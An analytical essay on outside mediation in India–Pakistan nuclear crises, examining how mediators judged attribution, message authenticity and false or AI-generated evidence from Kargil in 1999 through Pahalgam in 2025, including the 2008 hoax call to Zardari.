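# Synthetic Evidence and Outside Mediation in Nuclear Crises Between India and Pakistan

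## The crises, the mediators and the evidence they are shown

India and Pakistan have disputed the territory of Jammu and Kashmir since British rule ended in 1947 and they became separate states. Each claims all of it but governs only part, and a military line called the Line of Control separates the two parts. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Since 1986 they have come close to full-scale war eight times, most often after militants attacked a target on the Indian side. In nearly all of these crises, outside governments, chiefly the United States, carried messages between the two capitals and pressed both to stop. Governments that do this are mediators, whether or not the rivals accept the word.

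Mediators work from poor information. India and Pakistan often make conflicting claims about who attacked whom, what the other's army is doing and how much damage a strike did. AI can now produce video, speech and images realistic enough to pass as authentic, and some such fabrications circulated during the fighting of May 2025. How much these fabrications change mediators' work depends on what that work already involved.

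| Crisis | Trigger | Highest step of force | Who mediated | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Brasstacks, a very large Indian military exercise near the border | Both armies moved major formations towards the border | United States, in a minor role | Direct talks and a phased pull-back |
| 1990 | Uprising in Indian-administered Kashmir | Both armies reinforced; no strikes | United States, through an envoy to both capitals | Both sides pulled forces back |
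| 1999 | Pakistani troops seized heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control | Ground war in Kashmir, with Indian air strikes on India's own side of the line | United States, with other major powers in support | Pakistan withdrew |
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament, then on an army camp at Kaluchak | India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops; Pakistan mobilised in reply | United States, with Britain in support | Pakistan acted against some militant groups; India moved its troops back |
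| 2008 | Attack on Mumbai; 174 dead | Military alerts; no strikes | United States; China also urged restraint | Pakistan moved against the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba; the two armies' operations chiefs spoke |
| 2016 | Attack on an army camp at Uri; 19 soldiers dead | Indian raids across the Line of Control, which Pakistan denies took place | United States, in a minor role | Pakistan's denial removed the pressure to retaliate |
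| 2019 | Car bomb at Pulwama; at least 40 paramilitary troops dead | Indian air strike at Balakot, inside Pakistan; Pakistani air response | United States; others behind the scenes | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot |
| 2025 | Attack on tourists at Pahalgam; 26 dead | Missile and drone strikes on each other's mainland, including air bases | United States; Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain also engaged | Ceasefire on 10 May |

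India did not strike Pakistan after the attacks of 2001 and 2008. It answered the 2016 attack with a raid just across the Line of Control, the 2019 attack with aircraft, and the 2025 attack with missiles deep inside Pakistan. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials for BASIC, a London think tank. One of them expected the next confrontation to begin at the level of force where the last one stopped. Mediators also have less time to act. The stand-off of 2001–02 lasted about ten months, while the exchange of strikes in 2025 lasted four days.

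Even basic facts differ between sources. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), by Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb, compares the five crises from 2001 to 2025 and gives the death toll at Pulwama as 44. *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, gives it as 40. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and his paper with Zeb tends to follow Pakistan's version of contested events.

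### Why messages go through outsiders

The two governments hardly speak to each other in a crisis. After the attack on its parliament, India recalled its high commissioner, the equivalent of an ambassador, and later halved its staff in Islamabad. The hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) went unused throughout the crisis. In 2019 Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tried to telephone India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. India's high commissioner at the time recalls that India refused the call and offered to take any urgent message through him instead. Yusuf and Zeb, who collect these episodes, find that almost everything of substance passed through public statements or through Washington.

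A public threat reaches the enemy, the mediator and voters at home at the same time, and each may read it differently. A go-between may soften or garble a message. Where the two sides have no trusted direct line, an impostor can step in, as a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister did in 2008.

The hotline worked better in 2025. McClafferty's interviewees said the two armies kept using it, and the armies settled the ceasefire over it. But the officers who use it cannot stop the fighting until their political leaders decide to, and each side suspects the other of using the line to deceive.

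Washington can also offer monitoring and diplomatic cover, which a telephone line cannot. Daniel Markey, a South Asia specialist at the Stimson Center, told the center's online magazine, South Asian Voices (2025), that America's ability to see and hear what is happening on the ground can give one or both sides the confidence to accept a ceasefire. He also said that outside diplomacy gave Pakistan enough cover to withdraw from the fight with honour. Yusuf wrote in the 2018 essay *A New Look at Crisis Management in South Asia* that the two countries had never ended a serious crisis on their own since declaring themselves nuclear powers. The crisis of 1986–87, which ended largely through direct talks, came before those declarations.

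### Brokered bargaining

Cold War theories of nuclear crisis assume two players. In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, Yusuf argues that these theories do not fit regional rivals, because stronger states are also involved and badly want to prevent a nuclear war. Yusuf calls this three-sided contest brokered bargaining. Each rival tries to influence both its enemy and the mediator. The mediator fears escalation, and the rivals fear that defying the mediator will lead it to back the other side. Each rival therefore gains by looking dangerous enough to keep the mediator engaged but reasonable enough to keep it friendly.

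The mediator uses rewards and punishments to make both rivals put de-escalation ahead of their other aims. In the 2001–02 crisis, the United States issued travel advisories that cost the Indian economy heavily, and it also guaranteed Pakistan's promises to act against militants.

Yusuf built the theory on the crises of 1999, 2001–02 and 2008. The 2018 essay lists four conditions that made American mediation work in those crises: Washington was eager to lead, no other outside power competed with it, everyone set aside other interests until the crisis passed, and Washington could talk to both sides. Later crises fit these conditions less well. In 2016 the United States hinted that India was within its rights to strike. In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance called the fighting "fundamentally none of our business" a day or so before joining the effort to end it. Yusuf and Zeb think the pattern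 still held, since both sides stopped fighting abruptly once Washington took the lead.

Yusuf's theory is more about how states behave in a crisis than about the evidence they present, but it implies that if the mediator is part of the audience, showing it evidence is also a way of bargaining. Each side therefore has reason to choose what Washington sees and when, and to make the evidence look more alarming or more innocent than it is.

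India and Pakistan have both acted in ways that could influence outside governments during a crisis. On 25 February 2019 India sent foreign capitals a dossier of evidence supporting its accusation over the Pulwama bombing, and its aircraft struck Balakot the next day. In 2016 Pakistan showed foreign ambassadors a place that India said it had raided, to persuade them that nothing had happened there. The place was real, but Pakistan had organised the tour. In late December 2008 Pakistan announced that it was moving troops towards India from the Afghan border, where Washington wanted them, and American calls for restraint grew stronger straight afterwards. Pakistan did move some troops, but an outsider could not easily have told how far the move was a defence against India and how far it was a message to Washington.

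The same theory implies that governments have a reason to limit their deception. The mediator has its own satellites and intelligence, and a rival caught lying may lose the mediator's support. After the Mumbai attack, Pakistan at first deflected the charge that the gunmen had come from its territory, although foreign intelligence reports confirmed India's account, and the United States still pressed it to arrest suspects. Governments are therefore likely to slant or select evidence more often than they fabricate it. Militants, partisan broadcasters and anonymous online accounts have no standing with Washington to protect, so they lack this reason for restraint.

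### Whether the United States "mediates"

Since 1972 India's official position has been that disputes with Pakistan are for the two countries alone to settle. According to the Stimson Center paper, in practice New Delhi accepted temporary outside help, mostly American, in 1990, 1999 and 2001–02. But it resists any outside role in the Kashmir dispute itself.

The ceasefire of 10 May 2025 made the disagreement public, because President Donald Trump announced it before either government did and credited American mediation. India maintains that Pakistan's military asked for the ceasefire and that the two armies arranged it directly. India's foreign ministry acknowledged contact between Indian and American leaders that week but denied that they had discussed trade, according to PBS News' *India disputes Trump's claim that U.S. trade incentives led to ceasefire* (2025).

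General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, said after leaving the post that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had worked, and that India had further waves planned (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026). He also hinted that Washington learned of the ceasefire from Pakistan (Hindustan Times, *‘It didn’t leak from us’*, 2026).

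Pakistan gives Trump the credit. Mishra (2026), in *Pakistan PM Shehbaz Sharif Says Islamabad Will Remain Grateful To Trump*, reports that the prime minister called him a "man of peace", and Rao (2026), in *Donald Trump shares Shehbaz Sharif's UN speech thanking him*, describes Sharif repeating his thanks at the United Nations that September. In May 2025 Trump cited trade as an inducement, but by October 2026 he was citing a threat of 250 percent tariffs on both countries, as Senjo (2026) reports in *'250% tariff threat made India, Pak stop firing'*. Free Press Journal's *'250% Tariffs Or No Trade'* (2026) reports the same remarks along with India's continued rejection of any outside mediation.

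Independent analysts mostly take positions between these versions. The Stimson Center paper finds that the United States played a major role, above all in the last hours, and that no other outside government was as effective. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, likewise writes that the United States stepped in to broker the ceasefire, as it had in earlier crises. Four days after the ceasefire, Markey called the American role important but thought that Washington had "acted without coercion or incentives", since both sides already had their own reasons to stop. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the tariff account.

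The dispute over mediation is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. India does not deny that it was talking to Washington, only that the talks produced the ceasefire. India and Pakistan also each have a stake in whether the talks are called mediation. If India acknowledges a mediator in a crisis, that mediator might later claim a say over Kashmir, which Pakistan would like. The official accounts of how the crisis ended are therefore partisan, and what the outside government did is better evidence.

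### What a mediator has to judge

In roughly the order in which they arise, a mediator's staff face four questions.

- Who was behind the attack? This judgement is called attribution, and it covers both the people who carried out the attack and anyone who directed them.
- Is a message genuine? An ultimatum or an offer matters only if it comes from the person whose name is on it.
- What are the two militaries preparing to do? Troops, aircraft and missiles on the move may mean an attack, a precaution or a display for the mediator's benefit.
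- What did a strike do? The answer affects whether the side that suffered it will feel bound to hit back, and whether the side that launched it can afford to stop.

A mediator does not have to reach a public verdict or prove anything to the standard of a court. It usually wants the fighting to end, and it can often pursue that while the facts are still in dispute. In 2008 the United States said publicly that it had no evidence of Pakistani state complicity in the Mumbai attack, while urging India to hold back and pressing Pakistan to act against the accused. After the 2016 raids, the crisis subsided even though opinion stayed divided on what Indian forces had done.

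Questions about the next few hours, such as whether an ultimatum is real or missiles are about to be launched, therefore usually need immediate answers, while questions about the past can often wait.

Outside governments that leave the verdict open can still favor one side, and their early, informal views about blame can shape a crisis as much as a formal finding would. In 2025 India released little information tying Pakistan to the Pahalgam attackers, yet most outside governments were willing to accept India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. Markey argues that mixed early messages from Washington in both 2019 and 2025 gave India something like a green light for its first strikes.

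### Synthetic evidence and other false evidence

Synthetic evidence is video, audio, images or documents that someone has generated or altered with AI and offers as proof of a real event. A photograph offered as proof that a hangar was bombed counts if software has added detail the camera never recorded, even when the bomb did hit the hangar. An AI-made cartoon that mocks a general does not count, because it isn't offered as proof of an event.

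The definition covers several kinds of file. A deepfake is AI-made video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. McClafferty reports that deepfakes were prominent in May 2025, including fabricated recordings of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. A voice clone is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice, either recorded or live on a call. An intercept is a communication captured by someone other than its intended recipient, such as a tapped call between a gunman and a handler. A forged intercept presents an invented or altered conversation, and a voice clone is an obvious way to make one.

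Much false evidence involves no AI. Miscaptioned footage is real footage presented as showing a different place, time or event. In May 2025, for example, people shared a video from 2015 as proof that India had struck Kirana Hills, an alleged nuclear storage site in Pakistan. Game footage is a recording of a military video game passed off as combat. Selective editing cuts context or inconvenient parts from a genuine recording. People can also make false claims without any image or recording. On the last night of the 2025 fighting, Pakistan's chief military spokesman alleged that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own state of Punjab, but the Stimson Center paper found no evidence that this had happened.

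These differences determine which check will work. A detector, meaning software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a file, should pass the 2015 video as authentic because it is a real recording. Finding the earlier copy shows that the footage is old. There was no recording of the six missiles to examine, so a mediator could test that claim only against radar tracks, satellite images or debris on the ground.

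## Deciding who was behind an attack or incursion

Evidence that identifies the attackers often does not show whether anyone in a government ordered the attack, helped it or knowingly let it happen. A captured gunman can name the men who trained him without knowing who approved the mission. In most crises between India and Pakistan, outsiders identified the attackers quickly, but the Pakistani state's role has been much harder to establish, and it is what the two governments argue about most.

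### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999 Indian soldiers near Kargil came under fire from men who had occupied mountain positions on India's side of the Line of Control. Pakistan's government said the men were mujahideen, irregular Islamist fighters outside its control. Indian officers at first took them for Kashmiri militants. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kargil Conflict, The*, the officers needed several weeks to recognise the men as troops of the Northern Light Infantry, a force under the Pakistani army's command.

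William Milam, then the US ambassador in Islamabad, recalls in The Friday Times' *Revisiting the Kargil Misadventure* that Washington learned from the Pakistani army itself who was fighting at Kargil. Within a day or two of the government's statement that the fighters were mujahideen, Pakistan's director general of military operations called in the American and British military attachés and told them that a regular Pakistani unit was doing the fighting. Milam reported this to Washington and within hours had instructions to demand a withdrawal. When the Foreign Ministry official in charge of Indian affairs repeated the mujahideen story, Milam replied that the army had already contradicted it, and the official looked stunned. Milam suspects that the ministry's senior officials did not know either.

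In late May General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, was visiting Beijing and telephoned his chief of general staff, Lieutenant General Mohammad Aziz, in Rawalpindi every day. India's external intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, intercepted the calls, according to Outlook India. India used two of them, from 26 and 29 May, privately at first. Around 3 June an emissary, R. K. Mishra, took a tape and transcript to Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and indicated that India had more, NewsMobile reports. On 11 June, the day before Pakistan's foreign minister was due in New Delhi, India played both calls to journalists. The Indian Embassy's *Statement by External Affairs Minister* (1999) gives the purpose as exposing Pakistan's "game plan" and heading off any attempt to reopen the status of the Line of Control.

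No foreign government is known to have published a forensic test of the tapes. Outsiders believed them because they fitted other information. The calls matched a visit that Musharraf was known to be making, and the published extracts include a hotel room number. In *Kargil and Clinton*, published in Open Magazine, India's deputy ambassador in Washington at the time recalls that India's evidence agreed with American intelligence. He had an interest in saying so, but Milam's account also suggests that they agreed.

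Prominent Pakistanis also treated the calls as real. Sharif's aides said the tapes proved the generals had kept the operation a closely guarded secret, according to The News International's *Musharraf planned Kargil to scuttle Indo-Pak peace process*. A politician from Sharif's party later complained in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that Indian intelligence had bugged every word and done Pakistan great diplomatic harm by publishing it. The tapes supported Sharif's defence that the army had misled him, which weakens his allies' acceptance as evidence that the calls were real.

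The tapes can't have been what first convinced Washington, which had an admission from the Pakistani army before India published anything. They showed Sharif and the wider public how closely Musharraf was involved. The University of Texas' *India Update* notes that most international observers sided with India, and on 4 July Sharif agreed with President Bill Clinton to take concrete steps to restore the Line of Control. American alarm about a nuclear war also influenced that meeting, so the tapes were only part of the reason for the agreement.

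Pakistani officers considered making false intercepts of their own. Lieutenant General Shahid Aziz, a different officer from the one on the tapes, was then head of analysis at Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main intelligence agency. He later told Dawn about an internal briefing at which the DGMO, Tauqir Zia, proposed broadcasting pre-recorded messages in Pashto, a language spoken in Afghanistan and western Pakistan. Indian listeners would then conclude that Afghan fighters held the heights. Aziz objected that India would soon see through the trick, and after a long discussion Zia conceded that the truth could not stay hidden. If Aziz and Milam both remember correctly, Zia himself gave the foreign attachés the true account within days of this briefing. The recordings would have been easy to make, but hundreds of soldiers, some of whom India would kill or capture, would have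 contradicted them.

### The attack on India's parliament, 2001

Five gunmen attacked India's parliament complex on 13 December 2001, and all five died there. With no attacker left to question, Delhi police used numbers from the dead men's mobile phones to trace a Kashmiri named Mohammad Afzal, whom they arrested within days along with three other people. Television crews filmed him confessing. India blamed two Pakistan-based groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and said that Pakistan backed them. Pakistan condemned the attack, asked for proof and proposed a joint inquiry, which India refused. Pakistan's military spokesman suggested that India had staged the attack.

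The United States acted against the groups but did not address whether the Pakistani state had directed them. It designated Lashkar a foreign terrorist organisation that same month, soon after India publicly accused the group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Attacks in Mumbai, India, and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2008). It also designated Jaish. *The Unfinished Crisis* (2012), for which Polly Nayak and Michael Krepon interviewed many of the American officials involved, found that those officials shared little evidence with either side during the ten-month stand-off. Washington pressed Musharraf to ban the groups, and he did so in January 2002. Pakistan also arrested their leaders but later released them.

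The courts tested the evidence most rigorously, but too late to help a mediator. In 2005, almost three years after the crisis ended, India's Supreme Court refused to rely on Afzal's confession because the police had not followed the legal safeguards for taking it. The court upheld his conviction on the remaining evidence, which included the phone records. It also upheld the acquittal of another defendant, the lecturer S. A. R. Geelani. The case against him had relied on a genuine recording of a tapped call in Kashmiri, which the police and the defence translated differently.

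### Mumbai, 2008

On 26 November 2008 ten gunmen landed in Mumbai by sea and attacked hotels, the main railway station, a café and a Jewish centre over about 62 hours. The dead included Americans, Britons and Israelis, so several governments besides India's had their own reasons to investigate. Indian police captured one attacker alive.

American officials knew very little for the first two days. One official told Nayak and Krepon that their crisis teams were watching CNN for information to pass on. An email to Indian news organisations claimed responsibility for the attack on behalf of the "Deccan Mujahideen", an unknown group named after a region of India. Ashley Tellis, an expert on South Asian security, at first guessed that it was an Indian Muslim organisation, while an unnamed intelligence officer said that a Bangladeshi had led the operation. By Sunday, four days after the attack began,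 the Indian journalist Praveen Swami had published Indian intelligence findings that the email came from a computer in Pakistan. A user in Pakistan had also opened the account that sent it.

The planners also tried to disguise the attackers' voices. *A Decade on from the 2008 Mumbai Attack* (Mahadevan, 2019) describes how an Indian jihadist, Zabiuddin Ansari, taught the ten men Hindi phrases and Mumbai slang so that they would sound like locals when they telephoned television channels during the siege.

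The captured gunman, Ajmal Kasab, undid much of this. He told Mumbai police that nine other gunmen were in the city and that all ten were Pakistani. India then let the FBI question him directly, and he repeated that he was Pakistani, that he belonged to Lashkar, and that handlers in Karachi had directed the attack by mobile and internet telephone as it happened. A prisoner can repeat a false story to a second set of interrogators, especially if the first coached or frightened him. Kasab's account carried weight because investigators could check it against phones, bodies and equipment.

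The FBI did some of that checking itself. The gunmen had deleted the position data from a satellite-navigation handset they left in their dinghy, and Mumbai police could not recover it. FBI technicians recovered the data and traced it to Muzaffarabad in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. They also lifted fingerprints from an unexploded bomb and identified phone numbers. Investigators made four copies of the evidence, for the FBI, the CIA and Britain's MI6 and Scotland Yard.

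India had an intercept of Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, a senior Lashkar commander, giving orders to the gunmen. An American diplomat then serving in Islamabad called it "the smoking gun". The United States had itself intercepted a call between another Lashkar commander, Zarar Shah, and a gunman in the Taj hotel. In late December Pakistani officials announced that Shah, by then under arrest, had confessed.

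The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, could therefore argue from evidence when she reached Islamabad about a week after the attack began. Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani told her that Pakistan had nothing to do with it. Rice answered that either he was lying to her or his own people were lying to him, and then set out what the United States knew. On 7 December Pakistan raided a Lashkar camp and detained Lakhvi. Three days later the UN Security Council sanctioned him and the group's founder, Hafiz Saeed. The inquiry also delayed a decision in New Delhi, where Prime Minister Manmohan Singh seemed to want the facts first.

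Pakistan took 42 days to admit that Kasab was its citizen, and Gilani dismissed his national security adviser for saying so a few hours before other officials confirmed it. India compiled its case in a dossier, which Nayak and Krepon describe as a 52-page file that went from India to the CIA and then to Pakistan. Mahadevan describes a 69-page dossier that India gave to Pakistan in January 2009 and shared with 14 other countries that had lost citizens. It contained transcripts of the handlers ordering the killing of hostages.

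Later that month Pakistan's high commissioner in London became the first Pakistani official to suggest publicly that India might have fabricated the evidence, which British and American officers had already vetted. Pakistan's own Federal Investigation Agency later concluded "beyond any reasonable doubt" that Lashkar had carried out the attack. Its former head, Tariq Khosa, wrote in 2015 that his investigators had located the Karachi control room and seized the ship that carried the gunmen. In February 2011, however, the Lahore High Court dismissed the Indian evidence, including Kasab's confession.

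### Lashkar's guilt and the state's

Washington was far more cautious about whether Pakistan's government had directed the attack. On 5 December 2008 an unnamed Indian official claimed "clear and incontrovertible proof" that Lashkar had planned the attack with ISI's support. Two weeks later the Congressional Research Service reported suspicions about Pakistani state elements "but no known evidence" of their involvement. American officials privately knew more. A former senior policymaker told Nayak and Krepon that Washington soon learned ISI had known of the preparations, though it did not learn whether anyone at the top had ordered them. Some American diplomats in New Delhi doubted the Pakistani army's claim that it did not control Lashkar, but a colleague in Islamabad thought the group had splintered and was hiring itself out.

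Mahadevan cites a later and more damaging account by the journalist Steve Coll, who reported that Western intelligence officials confronted ISI's head of analysis with intercepts of serving ISI officers directing the gunmen. If Coll is right, the public American position understated the evidence that Washington or its allies had. The intercepts would show that serving officers took part, but not who had authorised them. ISI's chief at the time, Ahmad Shuja Pasha, reportedly told Pakistan's ambassador in Washington that the men were "our people" but that it had not been "our operation".

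Two later witnesses strengthened the case against individual officers. David Headley, a Pakistani-American who had scouted the targets, testified in a US court that ISI had trained him and that a serving officer, "Major Iqbal", had given him $28,500 of the $29,500 he received. Ansari, whom Saudi Arabia sent to India in 2012, said that ISI officers had been in the control room. Ansari and Headley, while held by different countries, both named a Major Sameer Ali. This is fairly strong evidence, but it came one to four years after India had to decide whether to go to war.

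Washington had good reason to keep the two questions apart. Some American officials feared that their own inquiry might produce proof of state direction, which could push India to attack. One diplomat later acknowledged to Nayak and Krepon that the material Washington handed over might have set off a war. A mediator that wants to prevent a war gains little from a finding that would justify one, so its caution about such a finding is not based purely on the evidence.

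After bombings in Mumbai killed 257 people in 1993, India gave the CIA an unexploded American-made detonator whose serial number matched stocks held by Pakistan's military. The CIA reasonably replied that someone could have stolen it, and later said that its laboratory had accidentally destroyed the detonator during testing. According to Mahadevan, many in the Indian security establishment concluded that Washington would overlook Pakistan's role unless American interests were at stake.

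India's restraint in 2008 also preserved the value of its evidence. Shivshankar Menon, then India's foreign secretary, later argued that a military strike would have led outsiders to treat the attack as another quarrel between India and Pakistan and blame both equally.

### Pulwama, 2019, and Pahalgam, 2025

After the Pulwama car bombing of 14 February 2019, Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility within hours and released a video of the bomber, a young man from the area. The White House called on Pakistan the same day to end its support for terrorist groups, before India had presented a case to anyone. Prime Minister Imran Khan offered to act if India supplied "actionable intelligence". India gave Pakistan a dossier on 27 February, the day after it had bombed Balakot. A month later Pakistan said that it had questioned 54 detainees, found no link to the bombing and needed more information.

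India's National Investigation Agency did not file a full case until August 2020. The case relied heavily on messages and pictures that investigators said they had found on a dead Jaish commander's phone. A court could therefore examine the evidence against Jaish only eighteen months after the air strike that evidence was supposed to justify.

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam on 22 April 2025. A little-known group called The Resistance Front claimed the attack online, then withdrew the claim several days later and blamed a hacker. Indian police named two Pakistanis and a local Kashmiri as suspects. The New York Times reported that Indian officials, briefing foreign diplomats, had pointed mainly to Pakistan's past support for militants, along with some technical intelligence. India published little of its evidence, but Pakistan's record was enough for most governments, as Joshua White observed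 in May 2025 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. India launched missiles on 7 May, fifteen days after the attack.

Pakistan denied any part in the attack. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif offered to join a "neutral, transparent and credible" investigation, but India did not take up the offer. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, suggested without giving evidence that the attack was a false-flag operation, staged by India to blame Pakistan. Asif also weakened the denial by telling Sky News that Pakistan had done the West's "dirty work" for three decades.

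An independent inquiry is a reasonable request when the accuser has published so little evidence. But Pakistan had also asked for evidence or joint inquiries after the attacks of 2001, 2008 and 2019, and its prosecution of the Mumbai suspects had stalled for years as judges changed. Foreign governments had reason to doubt that another inquiry would achieve anything. Those doubts were about Pakistan's good faith and did not help establish who fired the shots at Pahalgam.

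The case has since become stronger. In June 2025 the National Investigation Agency arrested two local men for sheltering the attackers and said that all three gunmen were Pakistani members of Lashkar, correcting the earlier police list. In July the US State Department designated The Resistance Front a terrorist organisation and described it as a front for Lashkar. Later that month Indian forces killed three men near Srinagar. India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that a laboratory had matched their rifles to cartridges from Pahalgam and that two of the men had Pakistani voter identity numbers.

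A sanctions monitoring team reported the same month that one UN member state said the attack could not have happened without Lashkar's support, while another rejected this and said Lashkar was defunct. In December 2025 the investigation agency filed charges that named a Pakistan-based handler, Sajid Jatt.

This evidence makes it likely that Lashkar or its offshoot carried out the attack, using Pakistani gunmen. However, the ballistic match comes from an Indian laboratory, and the gunmen are dead, so outside investigators cannot question them. The public evidence that ISI or the army ordered the attack is much weaker.

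### What mediators believed, and why

Mediators most trusted evidence they could obtain themselves. In 1999 Pakistan's own army briefed the American and British attachés. In 2008 American agents questioned Kasab, recovered data from the gunmen's equipment and listened to calls their own government had collected. When mediators had nothing comparable, as in 2019 and for the most part in 2025, they relied on what they already believed about Pakistan and the groups on its soil.

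Prior belief also influenced attribution in 2008. A senior American diplomat in Islamabad told Nayak and Krepon that officials there never seriously considered anyone but Lashkar. The evidence still mattered because it gave Rice something that Gilani could not easily deny, and because it let Washington hold Lashkar responsible without judging whether the Pakistani state was responsible too. Prior belief cannot separate the group's responsibility from the state's, because a long record of supporting militants makes state direction, tolerance and negligence all more plausible. An outside government that relies on the record alone can slide from blaming a Pakistani group to blaming Pakistan.

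The Mumbai detonator case shows a limit of this rule. The CIA had the object in its own laboratory, did not dispute where it came from, and still declined to draw the conclusion India wanted. Access can settle whether evidence is genuine, but a mediator's conclusions also depend on its interests, and in 1993 a rupture with Pakistan was not in the interest of the United States.

Mediators' prior beliefs have been fairly reliable on the narrow question of which group carried out an attack. In each attack from 2001 to 2025, the later evidence points to the group they first suspected or to its parent. Most of that evidence comes from India, though, and a mediator with a strong prior belief is unlikely to look for cases where that belief is wrong.

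### What a forgery would have had to survive

Forging the calls between Musharraf and Mohammad Aziz would have required two convincing voices, which software could supply today. But the forger would also have had to put Musharraf in the right hotel on the right days and refer correctly to a secret operation that most Pakistani generals knew nothing about. The calls would have had to persuade Sharif, who knew his army chief's voice, and agree with whatever American intelligence had picked up. If an invented call had blamed the army for a raid by real militants, the DGMO would have had no reason to confess to the raid.

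In 2001 a forged confession would have been easier to pass off as real than a fabricated phone call. No foreign agency is known to have questioned Afzal during the crisis, and courts did not reject his confession until years later. A fabricated call would have had to match the phone companies' records, but in the first weeks only Indian police were checking them.

Mumbai would have been the hardest case to fake. A forged handler call would have had to match the telephone and internet companies' logs, the handsets police recovered, interceptions by more than one intelligence service, and events that television cameras were filming at the time. The FBI's interview with Kasab would have exposed a forged confession. Comparing the recorded voice with Lakhvi's would have been another test, but Pakistan did not provide the voice sample India requested.

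A smaller forgery might still have worked. One fake call in which a handler deferred to an unnamed "major" would have been mixed in with many genuine ones, and it would have been relevant to the question Washington could not answer, whether ISI was giving the orders. Only a service with its own complete set of recordings could have noticed that the call was missing from them.

After Pulwama and Pahalgam, a forged call implicating Pakistan would have been the easiest forgery to believe, because it would have matched what most governments already believed. For the same reason, it would have changed few minds about who the attackers were, though it could have strengthened suspicions that the Pakistani state had directed them. A fabricated recording that cleared Pakistan would have faced far more suspicion. When The Resistance Front said that a hacker had posted its claim of responsibility for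 Pahalgam, outsiders without access to the account's login records had little except the group's reputation to help them judge whether that was true.

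## Confirming that a threat or message came from the person named

On the night of 28 November 2008, while gunmen still held part of the Taj hotel in Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened war. It took most of the next day, and a call from the US secretary of state, to establish that Mukherjee had made no such threat.

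### The hoax call of 28 November 2008

Zardari's staff were supposed to take a message and a number from such callers, then check with the foreign ministry and the high commission before returning the call. Dawn reported a week later that some senior staff skipped these steps and put the caller through because tension over the Mumbai attacks was so high. Zardari spoke in conciliatory terms, but the caller ignored them and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against the people behind the attacks.

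Officials called Prime Minister Gilani back from Lahore. The air force went to its highest alert, and on Saturday morning fighters carrying live ammunition flew over Islamabad and Rawalpindi. That afternoon security officials told reporters about the call and said the next 24 to 48 hours would be critical. One of them said Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Pakistan made no nuclear threat, then or later in the crisis, according to Yusuf and Zeb.

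Pakistan could easily have checked whether the threat was genuine, because its foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, was in New Delhi on an official visit and had spoken to the real Mukherjee by telephone that evening. No published account describes anyone in Islamabad asking Qureshi to check. Pakistan sent the air force chief's plane to bring him home, although he already had a seat on a flight that evening.

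Pakistani officials also appealed to Washington, Beijing and the Gulf states. Condoleezza Rice doubted the report, since Indian officials had been telling her for two days that they wanted to calm things down. She asked the State Department's operations center to call Mukherjee, but it could not reach him. Nayak and Krepon recount from her memoir that she then began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. In extracts from the memoir published by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, she tried again without success before Mukherjee called back. He told her that he was at home in his constituency and would hardly have left New Delhi if India were about to attack.

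Accounts differ on whether they spoke on Friday or Saturday. Dawn's sources said calm had begun to return by late Saturday evening.

### Conflicting accounts of the caller and the number

Mukherjee's denial did not settle the matter even within his own ministry. In *Mumbai Terror Attacks*, a confidential cable sent to Washington on 4 December, Ambassador David Mulford reported what Indian officials had told the embassy (U.S. Embassy New Delhi, 2008). On 1 December Gaitri Kumar, the foreign ministry official responsible for the Americas, said that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. Later that day India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, told Mulford that there had been no such call and that he would have known of one. On 3 December Kumar corrected her account, saying that Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by telephone and had called only Qureshi, without making any threat.

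Kumar did not explain the mistake. The embassy suspected that she had misinterpreted a precaution. Mukherjee's office had prepared notes for him in case Zardari called Prime Minister Singh and only Mukherjee could take the call.

The embassy accepted the corrected version because it matched Narayanan's account, a ministry press release of 28 November and what Mukherjee had told Rice in person. All of these came from the Indian government, so their agreement was weaker support than it looks. But it was the best evidence available, and the embassy did not report a settled view until six days after the call.

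Pakistan held to its version for longer, mainly because its staff had recorded the caller's number. Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011), by the Indian television interviewer Karan Thapar, says President Zardari complained to him about the threat on the Saturday. The next day India's high commissioner in Islamabad asked Thapar to ring Zardari and assure him that the call had been a hoax. Zardari replied that it was no hoax, because Pakistan had noted the number, which was said to be in India's foreign ministry.

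On 7 December Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said the call came from a "verified official phone number" of the Indian ministry. Two other officials still insisted the caller was Mukherjee himself, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Indian finance minister denies call to Pakistani president* (2008). RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Pakistan's government maintained it had verified the call before Zardari took it, which contradicted Dawn's sources.

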